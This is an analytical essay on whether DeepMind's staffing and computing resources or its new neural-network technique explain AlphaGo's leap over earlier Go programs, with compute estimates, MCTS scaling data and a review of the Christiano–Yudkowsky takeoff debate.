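Go was neglected relative to what capable organisations could have spent on it, as IBM's record shows. Thompson and colleagues count 480 specialised chess processors in IBM's Deep Blue for its match against Kasparov. For Fuego's tournament in 2009, IBM contributed 64 general-purpose cores and the work of two researchers. The company employed people who could work on Go and had already run a much larger project on chess, but it chose not to do the same for Go.

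The low spending does not show that more money would have helped. IBM may have judged that another board game would bring less publicity than the first, or that nobody yet had a method worth a large budget. Before 2012, the second judgement would have been easy to defend. The specialists at the meeting Champandard described thought a concerted effort would help, but by then neural networks had already improved. Their opinion is therefore better evidence of an opportunity in 2014 than of one dating back to 2006.

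Computer Go attracted attention but not much money, which probably affected some kinds of idea more than others. A student with a few PCs could write a new rule for playouts, test it over thousands of games and publish the result. With a dozen groups doing this and reading each other's papers, improvements to MCTS that needed little hardware or time were unlikely to stay undiscovered for long. The similarity that Rimmel and colleagues found between the best programs fits this. Training large networks for weeks and rebuilding a program around them required more machines and more engineers' time than most of these teams had, so ideas of that sort could stay untested for years even if many clever people knew about the problem.

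## DeepMind's people, money and machines

DeepMind had about ten times as many people working on Go as a typical rival. Its advantage in computing power was much larger, and by 2017 it used most of that power for training, which people watching the matches couldn't see.

### From two researchers to twenty authors

*Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025), which draws on interviews with two members of the team, reports that Google dates the start of AlphaGo to 2013. The project began with David Silver and Aja Huang. Chris Maddison, then advised by Ilya Sutskever of the Google Brain research group, joined in 2014. Other recollections suggest that serious work began around then. Silver told Hurley that the team spent about two years on AlphaGo before the Lee Sedol match. In the University of Toronto's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*, from early 2016, Maddison describes a small project that had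 grown over two years to an industrial scale, with many researchers and engineers.

Hurley puts AlphaGo's core team at about 12 people at its largest, including engineers, researchers, Go players and specialists in making networks run fast on particular chips. Brundage's estimate of 15 to 20 is closer to the author list of the 2016 *Nature* paper by Silver and colleagues, which has 20 names, 18 of them at DeepMind and two at Google in California. A core of 12 is compatible with 20 authors if some of them contributed for only part of the time. According to the paper, 12 authors worked on the networks, eight on the search and four on the system for testing versions against each other, with some overlap. Seventeen authors built some part of AlphaGo, and the other three only managed or advised. Silver and Huang were the only two who worked on all three parts.

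The AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues has 17 authors, ten of whom had also worked on the first AlphaGo paper. One of the newcomers was Fan Hui, whom DeepMind hired after AlphaGo beat him.

DeepMind's advantage in total labour was smaller than these headcounts suggest. If the core team grew evenly from two people to 12 in the two years before the Lee Sedol match, it averaged seven, which makes 14 person-years. All 20 authors working full time over the same period would make 40, which is certainly too high. Zen's two authors could have put in 12 person-years between 2009 and 2015 if they had worked on it full time, though they probably did not. But DeepMind had a dozen people working at once, so one could rewrite the search while another trained a network. Ioannis Antonoglou, for instance, worked on getting the networks to run efficiently on the available chips, which a lone programmer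 would have had to do along with everything else.

Hurley also describes how the team chose between ideas. Someone would go to a whiteboard and sketch a change, such as a network that reflected the symmetries of the Go board. The team would then run the code and enter its score on an internal leaderboard.

### Recruits from computer Go

Several members of the team had worked on computer Go before. Silver had built a program that learned to play on small boards, and he told Communications of the ACM that he then worked with Sylvain Gelly on MoGo. According to a University of Alberta timeline, he advised DeepMind as a consultant from its start-up days and joined full time in 2013. He had known Demis Hassabis, one of the company's founders, since they were students at Cambridge.

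Many others who worked on AlphaGo also came from the small field of computer Go, as the 2016 paper's reference list shows. Huang had published on Monte Carlo search in Go with Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, and with Müller, who led the Fuego team. Thore Graepel had co-written a paper on predicting Go moves in 2006. Sutskever had co-written another in 2008 that used convolutional networks, as AlphaGo later did. Rémi Munos, who had worked on MoGo, gave advice, according to the acknowledgements.

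At least four of the 20 authors had published on Go before the project began. Some of them had only changed employer, so the number of people working on Go grew by less than the size of DeepMind's team suggests. Brundage thinks their experience mattered, because the idea of policy and value networks and the order of the training stages drew on what Silver and Huang knew about Go. This makes it hard to attribute the team's contribution to either investment or a new technique. DeepMind's money let them work on Go full time with good engineers, but a company with the same budget and without Silver or Huang might have spent its first year learning what they already knew.

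### The purchase price and AlphaGo's share

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The University of Alberta timeline gives the reported price as over $500 million, while tianpan.co (2026), a blog review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, puts it at $650 million.

Neither figure measures what DeepMind spent on Go. The money went to DeepMind's owners for the whole company, whose other work included programs that learned Atari video games. Company-wide totals for pay or annual losses also cover more than Go. The two *Nature* papers give no budget for AlphaGo, and neither does *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), an essay for the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match.

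Assuming each person cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the labour would have cost roughly $4.2 million for 14 person-years or $12 million for 40. Both sums are small fractions of the purchase price. But even the lower sum is about four times the yearly sales of all Go software around 2010, so no Go programmer could have hoped to earn it back from customers.

Google, DeepMind's parent company, also provided software and computers. DeepMind spread the training over many chips using DistBelief, a system Google had built for large networks. *AlphaGo*, Google's announcement of January 2016, mentions the "huge amount of computing power" involved and extensive use of Google Cloud Platform, Google's service for renting out computers. Google owned the machines, so the true cost of using them was the value of whatever else it could have done with them.

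### The machines that played

The hardware that AlphaGo used during a game changed a great deal between versions, and so did the hardware that trained it.

| Version | Match compute | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 50 GPUs for about 29 days |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs; number of CPUs not given | Several months; hardware not given |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs in DeepMind's tests | Not given |
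| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 40 days; 64 GPU workers, plus an unstated number of machines for self-play |

CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are graphics chips, which suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. TPUs are chips Google designed specifically for neural networks, and they were new when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. The CPU counts in the 2016 paper are probably counts of cores, since the paper lists 48 CPUs for a single machine.

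In AlphaGo Fan, one machine held the search tree, while CPUs on other machines ran the playouts and GPUs ran the policy and value networks.

A larger cluster, with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, often appears in accounts of the Lee Sedol match. In the 2016 paper, it appears only in a test of how AlphaGo's strength grew with hardware. With two seconds a move, AlphaGo rated 28 Elo higher on this cluster than the version that played Fan Hui. Some accounts add the 48 TPUs to the cluster, which must be wrong because, according to the AlphaGo Zero paper, AlphaGo Lee used TPUs "rather than GPUs". The number of CPUs used in the Lee Sedol match remains unknown, so the figure of 1,920 has no support either.

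Thinking time also affects how much computation AlphaGo can do in a match. Fan Hui's formal games gave each side an hour, followed by periods of 30 seconds a move, while the games in Seoul gave each side two hours. AlphaGo also kept searching during its opponent's turn. Fan Hui won two of five informal games that had only the 30-second periods, but that result does not isolate the effect of computing power, because he had less time too.

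Master and Zero each ran on one machine with four TPUs, a twelfth of AlphaGo Lee's number. Master's figure comes from DeepMind's later tests, and the paper does not say what hardware it used for its 60 online wins. Zero could also have run on many machines, but the team chose the simplest arrangement. DeepMind used thousands of TPUs to train AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and some accounts wrongly attribute that number to AlphaGo. No version of AlphaGo used anything close to that many during a game.

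### Training AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee

All three stages of AlphaGo Fan's training ran on 50 GPUs, which makes

50 × (21 + 1 + 7) = 1,450 GPU-days

The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* give a week for the second stage instead of a day, which would raise the total to 1,750. Both totals leave out abandoned experiments, at least one repeat of the self-play stage that the paper mentions, and the computing needed to play more than 30 million games for the value network. DeepMind took a single position from each of those games. The 2016 paper implies far more self-play than the "hundreds of thousands of games against itself" in Hassabis's anniversary essay. The second stage alone used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games.

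Human games were easier for other groups to obtain than DeepMind's self-play games, each of which took computing time to generate. DeepMind gathered most of its human games from the KGS server, and took another eight million positions from Tygem, a second Go server, to train the crude move predictor for playouts. At about the same time, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh trained their own network without DeepMind's help. It predicted the expert's move correctly 44% of the time, compared with 57% for AlphaGo's. Small groups could therefore get enough human data to train a useful network.

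For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind used larger networks and trained them for longer. It also trained the value network on fast games played by the whole program, including search, whereas AlphaGo Fan's value network had learned from games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this process several times. A search runs the networks many times for each move, so each of these games must have taken far more computation, but the paper gives no total.

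### Training AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind trained two instances of AlphaGo Zero. The smaller one, which beat AlphaGo Lee, played 4.9 million games in three days. The larger one, which beat Master, had a network twice as deep and played 29 million games in 40 days.

Those 29 million games are close to the 30 million behind AlphaGo Fan's value network, but they were much more expensive. The policy network in AlphaGo Fan's games had chosen each move in a single evaluation. AlphaGo Zero searched before every move, with 1,600 simulations that each called on the network about once. If the games averaged 200 moves, which lies between the 150 that the 2016 paper gives for Go and Plaat's 250, the larger run needed

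29 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 9.3 trillion evaluations

Playing the games took almost 500 times as much computation as training the network on them. DeepMind trained it on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, about 6.3 billion positions in all. Learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it, so the training was equivalent to about 19 billion evaluations. The 64 GPU workers in the paper did only the training, so they were only part of the hardware behind AlphaGo Zero.

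The paper does not say how many machines played the games, but it says each search took about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, one machine playing one game at a time would take 27,000 days to play 29 million games. To finish in 40 days, DeepMind had to run about 670 games at once. The same calculation gives about 1,500 for the three-day run. The number of chips could be lower or higher than the number of games, because one chip may have served several games or one game may have used several chips. AlphaGo Zero's training may well have used hundreds or even thousands of TPUs.

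OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems and found a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work for a computer that does a million billion operations a second. AlexNet used two GPUs for five or six days, and OpenAI puts its total at about 0.0058. That gives AlphaGo Zero

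0.0058 × 300,000 ≈ 1,700 petaflop/s-days

presumably for the 40-day run. OpenAI aims to be right within a factor of two or three, so the true figure could be anywhere from 600 to 5,000.

The same method gives a much lower figure for AlphaGo Fan. OpenAI says that large projects of the period used GPUs rated at 5 to 10 trillion operations a second, and it usually assumes they achieve a third of their rated speed. On those assumptions, 1,450 GPU-days come to between 2.4 and 4.8 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero's training used roughly 350 to 700 times as much computation as AlphaGo Fan's. Even the smaller instance of AlphaGo Zero, which played a sixth as many games and had a network half as deep, would have needed about 140 petaflop/s-days, at least 30 times as much as AlphaGo Fan.

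AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee using a twelfth as many TPUs during play. The resources used to train the two programs can't be properly compared, because DeepMind's paper doesn't list the hardware used to train AlphaGo Lee. The match result is therefore good evidence that the finished program used its chips better, but weaker evidence that DeepMind had found a way to reach the same strength with fewer resources overall.

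The dollar cost of the training depends on who pays. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs of the time used hardware that cost "single digit millions of dollars" to buy, and that each run's share of that price was much smaller. If Google had bought $5 million of machines and used them for three years, 40 days would account for about $180,000. An outsider renting machines at $10 an hour would pay about $6.4 million, because the self-play comes to about 640,000 machine-hours at 0.4 seconds a move. Neither figure includes the earlier runs in which DeepMind tuned the search settings, or the salaries of the program's designers.

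### DeepMind against a typical rival

Before AlphaGo, a typical leading program had one or two authors and ran on at most 64 cores. Few programs used GPUs, although Brundage reports that Facebook's new program could use 64. In DeepMind's own tournament, Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on eight, which was less hardware than they had at some public events, so a comparison based on that tournament would make DeepMind's advantage look larger.

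The table's comparison of match compute assumes that one GPU does as much arithmetic as 50 to 100 CPU cores. It omits the TPU versions because neither *Nature* paper gives a comparable rate for those chips. The ratios do not show how much stronger Zen would have been on DeepMind's cluster, because a program without neural networks had little use for GPU arithmetic.

The older programs trained no large networks, so their training compute was close to zero, and dividing AlphaGo's training compute by theirs could give almost any ratio. AlexNet is a more useful comparison because it shows how much training a small university group could do with two GPUs in 2012.

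| Resource | Small team | DeepMind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, core team | 1–2 | 12 | 6–12 |
| People, all authors in 2016 | 1–2 | 20 | 10–20 |
| Match compute, AlphaGo on one machine | 64 cores | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 7–13 |
| Match compute, AlphaGo Fan | 64 cores | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 150–300 |
| Training compute, AlphaGo Fan | 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (AlexNet) | 2.4–4.8 petaflop/s-days | 400–800 |
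| Training compute, AlphaGo Zero | 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (AlexNet) | About 1,700 petaflop/s-days | 300,000 |

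## The argument that resources explain the jump

If DeepMind's advantages in people and computing power were enough to produce AlphaGo's lead, the lead needs no other cause. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Before 2014, capable organisations spent far less on Go programs than they could have.
2. DeepMind then spent much more than anyone had before.
3. A large increase in spending on a neglected problem buys unusually large gains.
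4. AlphaGo's gain was about what DeepMind's increase should have bought.
5. So technique need not have jumped.

The evidence on people and machines supports the first two premises well. The dispute is about the next two and whether the conclusion follows. Miles Brundage and Paul Christiano come closest to making this argument, but neither draws its conclusion.

### Brundage's adjustments

Brundage wrote before the Lee Sedol match, so he was judging the version that had beaten Fan Hui. He asks readers to adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how big an advance it was.

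On hardware, Brundage argues that a field has more than one state of the art at a time, including the best performance a small team can get from modest computing power and the best that more than a dozen leading researchers can get from an enormous amount of it. Comparing AlphaGo on its cluster with Crazy Stone mixes the two. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo ranged from about 2,200 Elo on the weakest machine to well over 3,000 on the largest, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. Brundage concludes that the date of the project affected how sudden the result looked. The same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman player ten or twenty years earlier, and they might have taken Go from amateur to superhuman in one leap if they had arrived ten or twenty years later.

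He makes slightly too much of the hardware adjustment. He calls the one-chip AlphaGo only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, but it was some 300 points stronger, which is enough to win 85% of games and equals a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate. Using one chip also reduced only the compute used during matches. The program kept its fully trained networks, so it still benefited from most of what DeepMind had spent on development.

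Brundage's adjustment for data has mattered less over time. He thought a program trained only by self-play would be more impressive, and AlphaGo Zero was trained that way. Access to human games therefore can't explain the later and larger part of AlphaGo's lead.

The adjustment for effort is based on the idea that a large group of experts can be expected to make progress on whatever they work on. Brundage compares the project's scale with that of Deep Blue and of Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying the algorithm it already used for Atari games to Go.

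From this he concludes only that people should be "at least slightly" less surprised by AlphaGo. He thinks it probably did improve on earlier programs on equal hardware, and he calls it an impressive achievement. He says it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo beat a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort, partly because few people model such trends carefully. He also leaves open whether the policy and value networks were a significant advance. He gives reasons to expect some extra progress from DeepMind's spending, but he does not claim that the spending explains the whole jump.

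### Christiano on neglect

Christiano goes further in the 2021 discussion with his colleagues, saying that DeepMind could make a lot of progress at Go because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". He distinguishes this from cases where people are already working hard on a problem and someone has a cleverer idea. He finds it unsurprising that AlphaGo beat professionals while still a prototype, since it had taken far more engineering effort than any previous Go program. In his view, large jumps happen mostly in areas where few people work, while translation and image recognition, which many people work on, have improved gradually through long effort.

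*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the wider debate, illustrates a related point about human evolution with an imaginary company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units. The jump is that large only because the company had neglected something obvious for years. On the investment account, Go programs had a similar backlog of neglected improvements. The comparison holds only if the missing part was obvious, though. Any manager knows that a company needs a sales department, but it was much less clear in 2013 that a Go program needed a value network.

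Christiano's best guess was that AlphaGo ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. This is compatible with his claim about neglect, because that trend measures strength against calendar time. A team that does ten years' worth of work in two will be far ahead of the trend, but its program may be just as strong as one would expect from its spending.

Christiano prefers to include spending. In an exchange a week earlier (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he says he would look at how fast Elo improved with time or with spending on research and development, and he guesses that the trend would roughly continue through AlphaGo. A forecast would depend on how strength responds to spending as the work moves from one programmer to a large team, but he expects most reasonable formulas to give about the right answer. He also says he doesn't know in much detail what happened in board games,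 so his view is closer to a prediction than to an account of the evidence.

### Whether the gain matched the spending

Christiano did not work out the relationship between spending and strength, and the available figures don't settle it. AlphaGo Zero was 3,285 points above Crazy Stone. Five years of progress at the old rate would account for 1,000 of those points, leaving about 2,300. If every doubling of resources adds the same number of points, the number each doubling must have added depends on which resource one counts.

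Measured by number of people, DeepMind's increase in resources was about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, so each doubling must have added nearly 700 points. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much training compute as a small team had used for AlexNet, which is about 18 doublings at some 125 points each. Grace's figure for earlier programs was roughly 100 points per doubling, so 125 would be quite ordinary, but 700 would need some other explanation.

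The calculation based on training compute favours the investment explanation, but it depends on the new technique. DeepMind could use so much computing power in training only because its chosen method turned training into playing strength.

Another reasonable formula makes the yearly gain proportional to the number of people at work, but it doesn't explain why AlphaGo improved about seven times as fast as earlier programs. The earlier progress came from the whole field, whose main programs had about as many people between them as DeepMind had authors, so DeepMind's team was hardly an increase. The formula fits well only if AlphaGo's core team is compared with a typical rival's, since the core team was six to twelve times as large.

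These results differ too much to support Christiano's confidence that most reasonable formulas would be roughly right, but they don't show that he is wrong about the cause. Until someone measures how strength in Go responded to spending, the claim that DeepMind's gain was about what its spending would predict remains a plausible guess.

Even if the guess is correct, there may still have been a breakthrough in technique. A graph of strength against research spending includes gains from new methods that the spending produced. Grace attributes only about half of the earlier progress in Go to faster hardware, and much of the rest came from better methods, including MCTS. AlphaGo could therefore fall exactly on such a trend because DeepMind's money had paid for a breakthrough. Showing that no breakthrough was needed would require evidence that the same money would have produced about the same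 strength with the old technique, which is a much stronger claim.

### The reply from technique

A company with money still has to know what to build. In 2014 a rich company could have hired 20 people to write rules for a program like GNU Go, or to refine the playouts of an MCTS program, and might have got little for its money. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the general point with the Wright brothers, who succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than a failed one with four times the wingspan.

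Yudkowsky applies the idea to AlphaGo. In his 2021 comments, he writes that an earlier system can share 19 of a later system's 20 important insights without having 95% of its ability. AlphaGo contained only "a very small amount of innovation" if one counts all the standard parts that DeepMind took from existing AI, such as the basic arithmetic of neural networks. Yet it broke the trend in Go, so a small change in design can produce a large gain in performance. The technology had many ancestors, but they were not a series of steadily stronger Go players.

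Five years earlier, during the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky (2016) had described the innovation differently in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*: "One company with a big insight jumped way ahead of everyone else." A "big insight" can also be "a very small amount of innovation" if the idea added little to what AI researchers already knew but greatly improved how well programs played Go. The change of emphasis does make his position harder to distinguish from Christiano's, because if AlphaGo contained few new ideas, having the money to combine old ones thoroughly matters more.

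The 2016 article also contains an argument against the idea of a backlog. As far as Yudkowsky knew, DeepMind had reused MCTS but very few of the refinements that had made the best open-source Go programs strong. If AlphaGo had won by applying ten years of neglected improvements to Go programs, it should have contained more of them. Brundage points out that AlphaGo's search included some hand-made features, so the break with earlier programs was not complete. If there was a backlog, most of it was in neural-network research, where many people were already working, and the neglected task was applying that research to Go.

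Both sides can therefore accept that AlphaGo's ideas had precursors. Christiano can argue that the extra effort must have made the difference because so little in the design was new, while Yudkowsky can argue that AlphaGo shows how little novelty a jump requires. Finding another precursor would not help decide between them. The 600-point gains from single changes to AlphaGo Zero's networks are more useful evidence, and they favour Yudkowsky's view. But they don't rule out investment as a cause, since DeepMind had to train large networks to find out how much each change helped.

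Yudkowsky does give resources a role, but only after an initial success. In the pattern he draws from AlphaGo, a company gets an exciting result, adds a lot of research effort and computing power, and has a more impressive result five months later. AlphaGo's history is at least compatible with this, since the team started small. If DeepMind added people because the early networks played well, then its increase in spending was partly a consequence of the technique.

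He also suspects that the investment account relies too much on hindsight. In the discussion with Christiano, he says that people can always tell a story afterwards in which an event was normal and predictable, but he doesn't remember the AI field announcing a year before AlphaGo that it was about to beat the professionals. Christiano answers that he and others were making the same arguments in the past.

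The forecasts give each of them some support. The game specialists who thought that a company like Google could speed up progress were right. But Yudkowsky recalls that skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and that he didn't disagree. Brundage thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, partly because of a calculation from DeepMind's tests. He extended the relationship between graphics chips and Elo to about five minutes of thinking per move, which gave a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. His forecast from resources was successful, but it relied on results that AlphaGo had already achieved. He predicted what more computing power would do for the new technique, and he could not have done so from the records of older programs.

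The emphasis on technique did not produce a better forecast. Yudkowsky (2017) admits in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

### What it means to explain the jump

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "explain". Christiano is mostly interested in prediction, so for him resources explain the jump if someone who knew DeepMind's spending could have expected roughly this much progress. In everyday use, a cause explains an event if the event would not have happened without it, and resources and technique can both pass that test. People who ask how much of the jump came from each want a way to divide the Elo points between the two.

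To see whether this is possible, we can compare four programs, each combining an old or new technique with small or large resources. The table gives invented numbers for each program's Elo gain over the one with the old technique and small resources.

| | Small resources | Large resources |
|---|---|---|
| Old technique | 0 | 300 |
| New technique | 500 | 1,400 |

Among real programs, the pre-2015 versions of Crazy Stone and Zen belong at the top left and AlphaGo at the bottom right. The total jump in this example is 1,400 points.

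Suppose a team first gets more resources and then adopts the new technique. The resources add 300 points and the technique adds another 1,100. If the team adopts the technique first, the technique adds 500 points and the resources then add 900. The starting and final programs are the same in both cases, but the number of points credited to each factor depends on which came first.

One way out is to average over the two orders:

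technique: (500 + 1,100) ÷ 2 = 800

resources: (300 + 900) ÷ 2 = 600

These shares add up to 1,400 points. Game theorists have a standard version of this method for any number of causes, called the Shapley value. On their own, the two improvements would add 300 and 500 points, or 800 altogether. The other 600 points appear only when a program has both, and averaging splits them equally between the two causes. An equal split is a fair rule for partners dividing a profit, but nothing about Go makes half the correct share.

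Another common method is to estimate how much strength would be lost without one of the causes. Without the new technique, the strongest program in the example would lose 1,100 of its 1,400 points, or 79%. Without the large resources, it would lose 900, or 64%. It is therefore true both that most of the gain depended on technique and that most of it depended on resources. The percentages add up to more than 100 because both include the 600 points that require technique and resources together.

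If the effects of technique and resources simply added up, the bottom-right program would gain 800 points, 500 from technique and 300 from resources, whichever was added first. AlphaGo was probably not like that, because its networks needed far more computing power than older programs could put to good use. When each cause makes the other more valuable, no single division of the credit is correct.

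Even the share of the gain that needs both causes depends on the unit. Suppose that in the invented example, as in DeepMind's ratings, a stone is worth more Elo at higher levels, with each stone worth 200 points up to a gain of 500 and 370 points after that. The gains are then 1.5 stones for resources alone, 2.5 for technique alone and about 4.9 for both. The part that needs both causes is 0.9 stones, or 19% of the total, compared with 43% in Elo.

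The same problem affects Christiano's suggestion, in the exchange with Yudkowsky, to hold resources fixed and watch how results improve. This isolates technique, but the measured gain depends on the level of resources chosen. In the example, the new technique is worth 500 points to a small team and 1,100 to a large one. Brundage's separate states of the art for small and large projects avoid this problem because they allow both answers.

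It makes more sense to ask about one change at a time, such as how much Crazy Stone or Zen would have gained from a cluster like AlphaGo's, a test Brundage wanted to see. Issawiki discusses whether Go would still have jumped if there had been a commercial reason to work on it earlier, and compares this with a proposed experiment on AI progress more generally. In that experiment, researchers who knew only the neural-network methods of the 1970s or 1980s, or students whose education was "incomplete in the right ways", would get modern hardware and try to match modern results. Such a trial could help estimate how much large resources add to an old technique. Real programs that had only one of AlphaGo's two advantages offer cheaper but less controlled evidence.

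## What more resources did for the older technique

Some MCTS teams used very large computers years before AlphaGo. The extra hardware made their programs stronger, but with diminishing returns, and better code on a small machine often did more. No MCTS team ever had as many people as DeepMind, so the effect of a larger staff is much less certain.

### MoGo on a supercomputer

On 7 August 2008, at the US Go Congress in Portland, MoGo ran on the Dutch supercomputer Huygens and played Myungwan Kim, an 8 dan professional. With nine handicap stones, MoGo won by 1.5 points. The small margin means little, because an MCTS program tries only to win, whatever the margin, and Kim saw MoGo give up stones to protect its lead. He told the American Go E-Journal (2008) that he had no chance at nine stones and that even eight would be difficult. In three faster games, however, he won at nine and eleven stones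 and lost at twelve.

The next day, the Mogo Team wrote to other programmers that the program had run on 25 of the machine's 104 nodes, using 800 cores and performing almost 15 trillion operations a second. The team put Deep Blue's speed at 11 billion, which would make MoGo's hardware over 1,300 times as fast, though the Deep Blue figure probably leaves out its specialised chess chips. Yet Kim rated MoGo at only two or maybe three dan. Other MCTS programs reached that level within a few years on far smaller machines.

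David Doshay, the programmer who had suggested the match, told the American Go E-Journal that programs had improved by nine stones in a year, and he suspected that the next nine would "fall quickly". Programs took four years to gain the next five, when Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan professional, with a four-stone handicap in 2012. Zen ran on 26 cores in that year's tournaments. Two games are weak evidence, but faster chips can hardly account for a gain of five stones with about a thirtieth as many cores as in the earlier match, so most of it must have come from better programming.

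MoGo did not win the main tournaments on large machines either. The team's poster, *Supercomputer beats Go pro* (2008), lists 10 to 25 nodes of Huygens as its current hardware and a silver medal at that October's Olympiad in Beijing. *On the Scalability of Parallel UCT* (Segal, 2011) reports that at the next Olympiad, Zen on one four-core machine beat both MoGo on twenty 32-core machines and Fuego on ten eight-core machines. MoGo had 160 times as many cores as Zen. At 100 Elo per doubling, that advantage would have been worth over 700 points, and MoGo should have won 98% of its games against an equally well-written program. Either Zen's code was worth several hundred points more than MoGo's, or most of MoGo's cores were adding very little, and probably both were true.

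### Gains per doubling

Giving one program more time or more simulations measures the effect of computing power better than tournaments do, because the code stays the same. Grace's figure of about 100 Elo per doubling of computing power comes from tests of three MCTS programs, Pachi, MoGo and the much weaker FatMan. In the middle of the range tested, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time, and further doublings added less.

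The experiment with MoGo and FatMan also shows roughly how many extra playouts better code was worth. To make the two programs about equally strong at the start, the experimenters allowed MoGo 64 playouts a move and FatMan 1,024. MoGo's better design was therefore worth a 16-fold increase in playouts, or four doublings. It may have reduced computing time by less than that, since a more careful playout usually takes longer.

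Segal measured the same decline in Fuego. He ran it on a single core and had it play 1,000 games against itself at each setting, giving one side twice as much time as the other. The advantage from doubling shrank as both sides got more time, and Segal concluded that extra search could add strength only up to a limit.

Spreading a search over many machines caused a separate loss. MCTS chooses each branch using the results of earlier simulations, but simulations that run at the same time cannot use each other's results. On Huygens, each node built two trees of its own, and the nodes exchanged results only every 350 milliseconds. Between exchanges, many cores could spend time on a move that another node's results had already shown to be bad. Segal simulated an ideal machine whose cores all shared one tree without delay, and found useful gains up to 512 cores. His working versions for real clusters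 gained little beyond 32. Better engineering could narrow that difference, and DeepMind had the engineers to do it, but even the ideal machine would still have been subject to Fuego's upper limit.

### Errors that more simulations repeat

The upper limit exists because playouts contain systematic errors as well as random ones, and running more playouts reduces only the random error. Suppose Black would certainly win a position with correct play but wins only 40% of playouts because both sides play badly in them. The program's estimate of Black's chance of winning will usually be within ten percentage points of 40% after 100 playouts and within one point of 40% after 10,000, although the correct figure is 100%.

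Capturing races often cause such errors. In a capturing race, each player tries to capture the other's surrounded group first, and the winner may depend on one exact sequence of moves. Another difficult case is seki, in which two groups both survive because whichever player attacks first loses stones. A strong player leaves a seki alone, but a nearly random player eventually makes the losing move, so the playouts treat a settled position as undecided.

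The search tree can in principle correct these errors, because it chooses moves inside the tree by their results rather than at random. But it has to reach the end of the fight, and a Go board often has several fights at once. If three separate fights each take ten moves, five by each player, and every attack gets an immediate answer, the players can mix the three sequences in 756,756 different orders. A simple tree would treat each order as a separate line of play, so doubling the number of simulations makes little difference.

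Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) report in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that MoGo used extra processors efficiently and did well in self-play, but that in some situations more time per move "does not solve anything". They expected better results from large machines on problems where playouts are less biased than in Go. Self-play can hide this limit because both copies of the program misjudge the same positions, so neither can exploit the other's mistakes. Professional players can exploit them, which is one reason Elo gains from self-play probably overstate the improvement against people.

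Aja Huang and Martin Müller studied these positions around the time that Huang and David Silver were starting AlphaGo. In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (Huang and Müller, 2013), they tested programs on capturing races and seki, and most MCTS programs did badly. A few of the best could apparently judge most of the positions correctly in their playouts, but the positions were hard to solve by searching the whole board. The best programmers had corrected errors by improving the playouts, which helps explain how Zen, running on four cores, could beat programs on much larger machines. MCTS could therefore still improve with more of this work.

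### A trend line through 104 results

Thompson and colleagues compared the strength of Go programs with the computing power they used in play, across 104 observations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo. Computing power accounted for 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess.

It is tempting to use this slope to work out whether hardware could explain AlphaGo Fan's lead. Christiano put that version four or five stones above the best programs of 2012, which is 920 to 1,150 points at 230 a stone. The required increase in computing power would be

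10^(920/246) ≈ 5,500 times for four stones

10^(1,150/246) ≈ 47,000 times for five stones

AlphaGo Fan used 150 to 300 times as much computing power in its match as a 64-core rival would have, or 370 to 740 times as much as Zen did with 26 cores in 2012. By this calculation, the extra hardware falls far short of explaining AlphaGo's jump in strength.

But the calculation mixes two rating scales. Thompson and colleagues converted most ranks at 100 points each, so four or five stones are only 400 to 500 points on their scale. Correcting for this lowers the required increase to between 42 and 108 times, and AlphaGo Fan had more than enough hardware for that. Grace's figure of 100 Elo per doubling gives an answer between the original and corrected ones. Her figure comes from games between programs, so DeepMind's 230 points a stone is the closer match for it.

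| Assumption | Points for 4–5 stones | Increase in computing power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 246 Elo per tenfold increase, scales mixed | 920–1,150 | 5,500–47,000 times |
| 246 Elo per tenfold increase, one scale | 400–500 | 42–108 times |
| 100 Elo per doubling, with no decline | 920–1,150 | 590–2,900 times |

The last row is the most relevant to MCTS, although it overstates the gain because it leaves out diminishing returns. The middle row uses consistent units, but it cannot show how much hardware alone would have helped an MCTS program. The 104 observations cover several techniques, and newer programs usually had better methods as well as faster machines, so the slope includes some progress that came from better methods. On DeepMind's scale, the slope is about 170 Elo per doubling, well above the 100 that a single program gained from more computing power. Much of the difference probably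 comes from improved technique.

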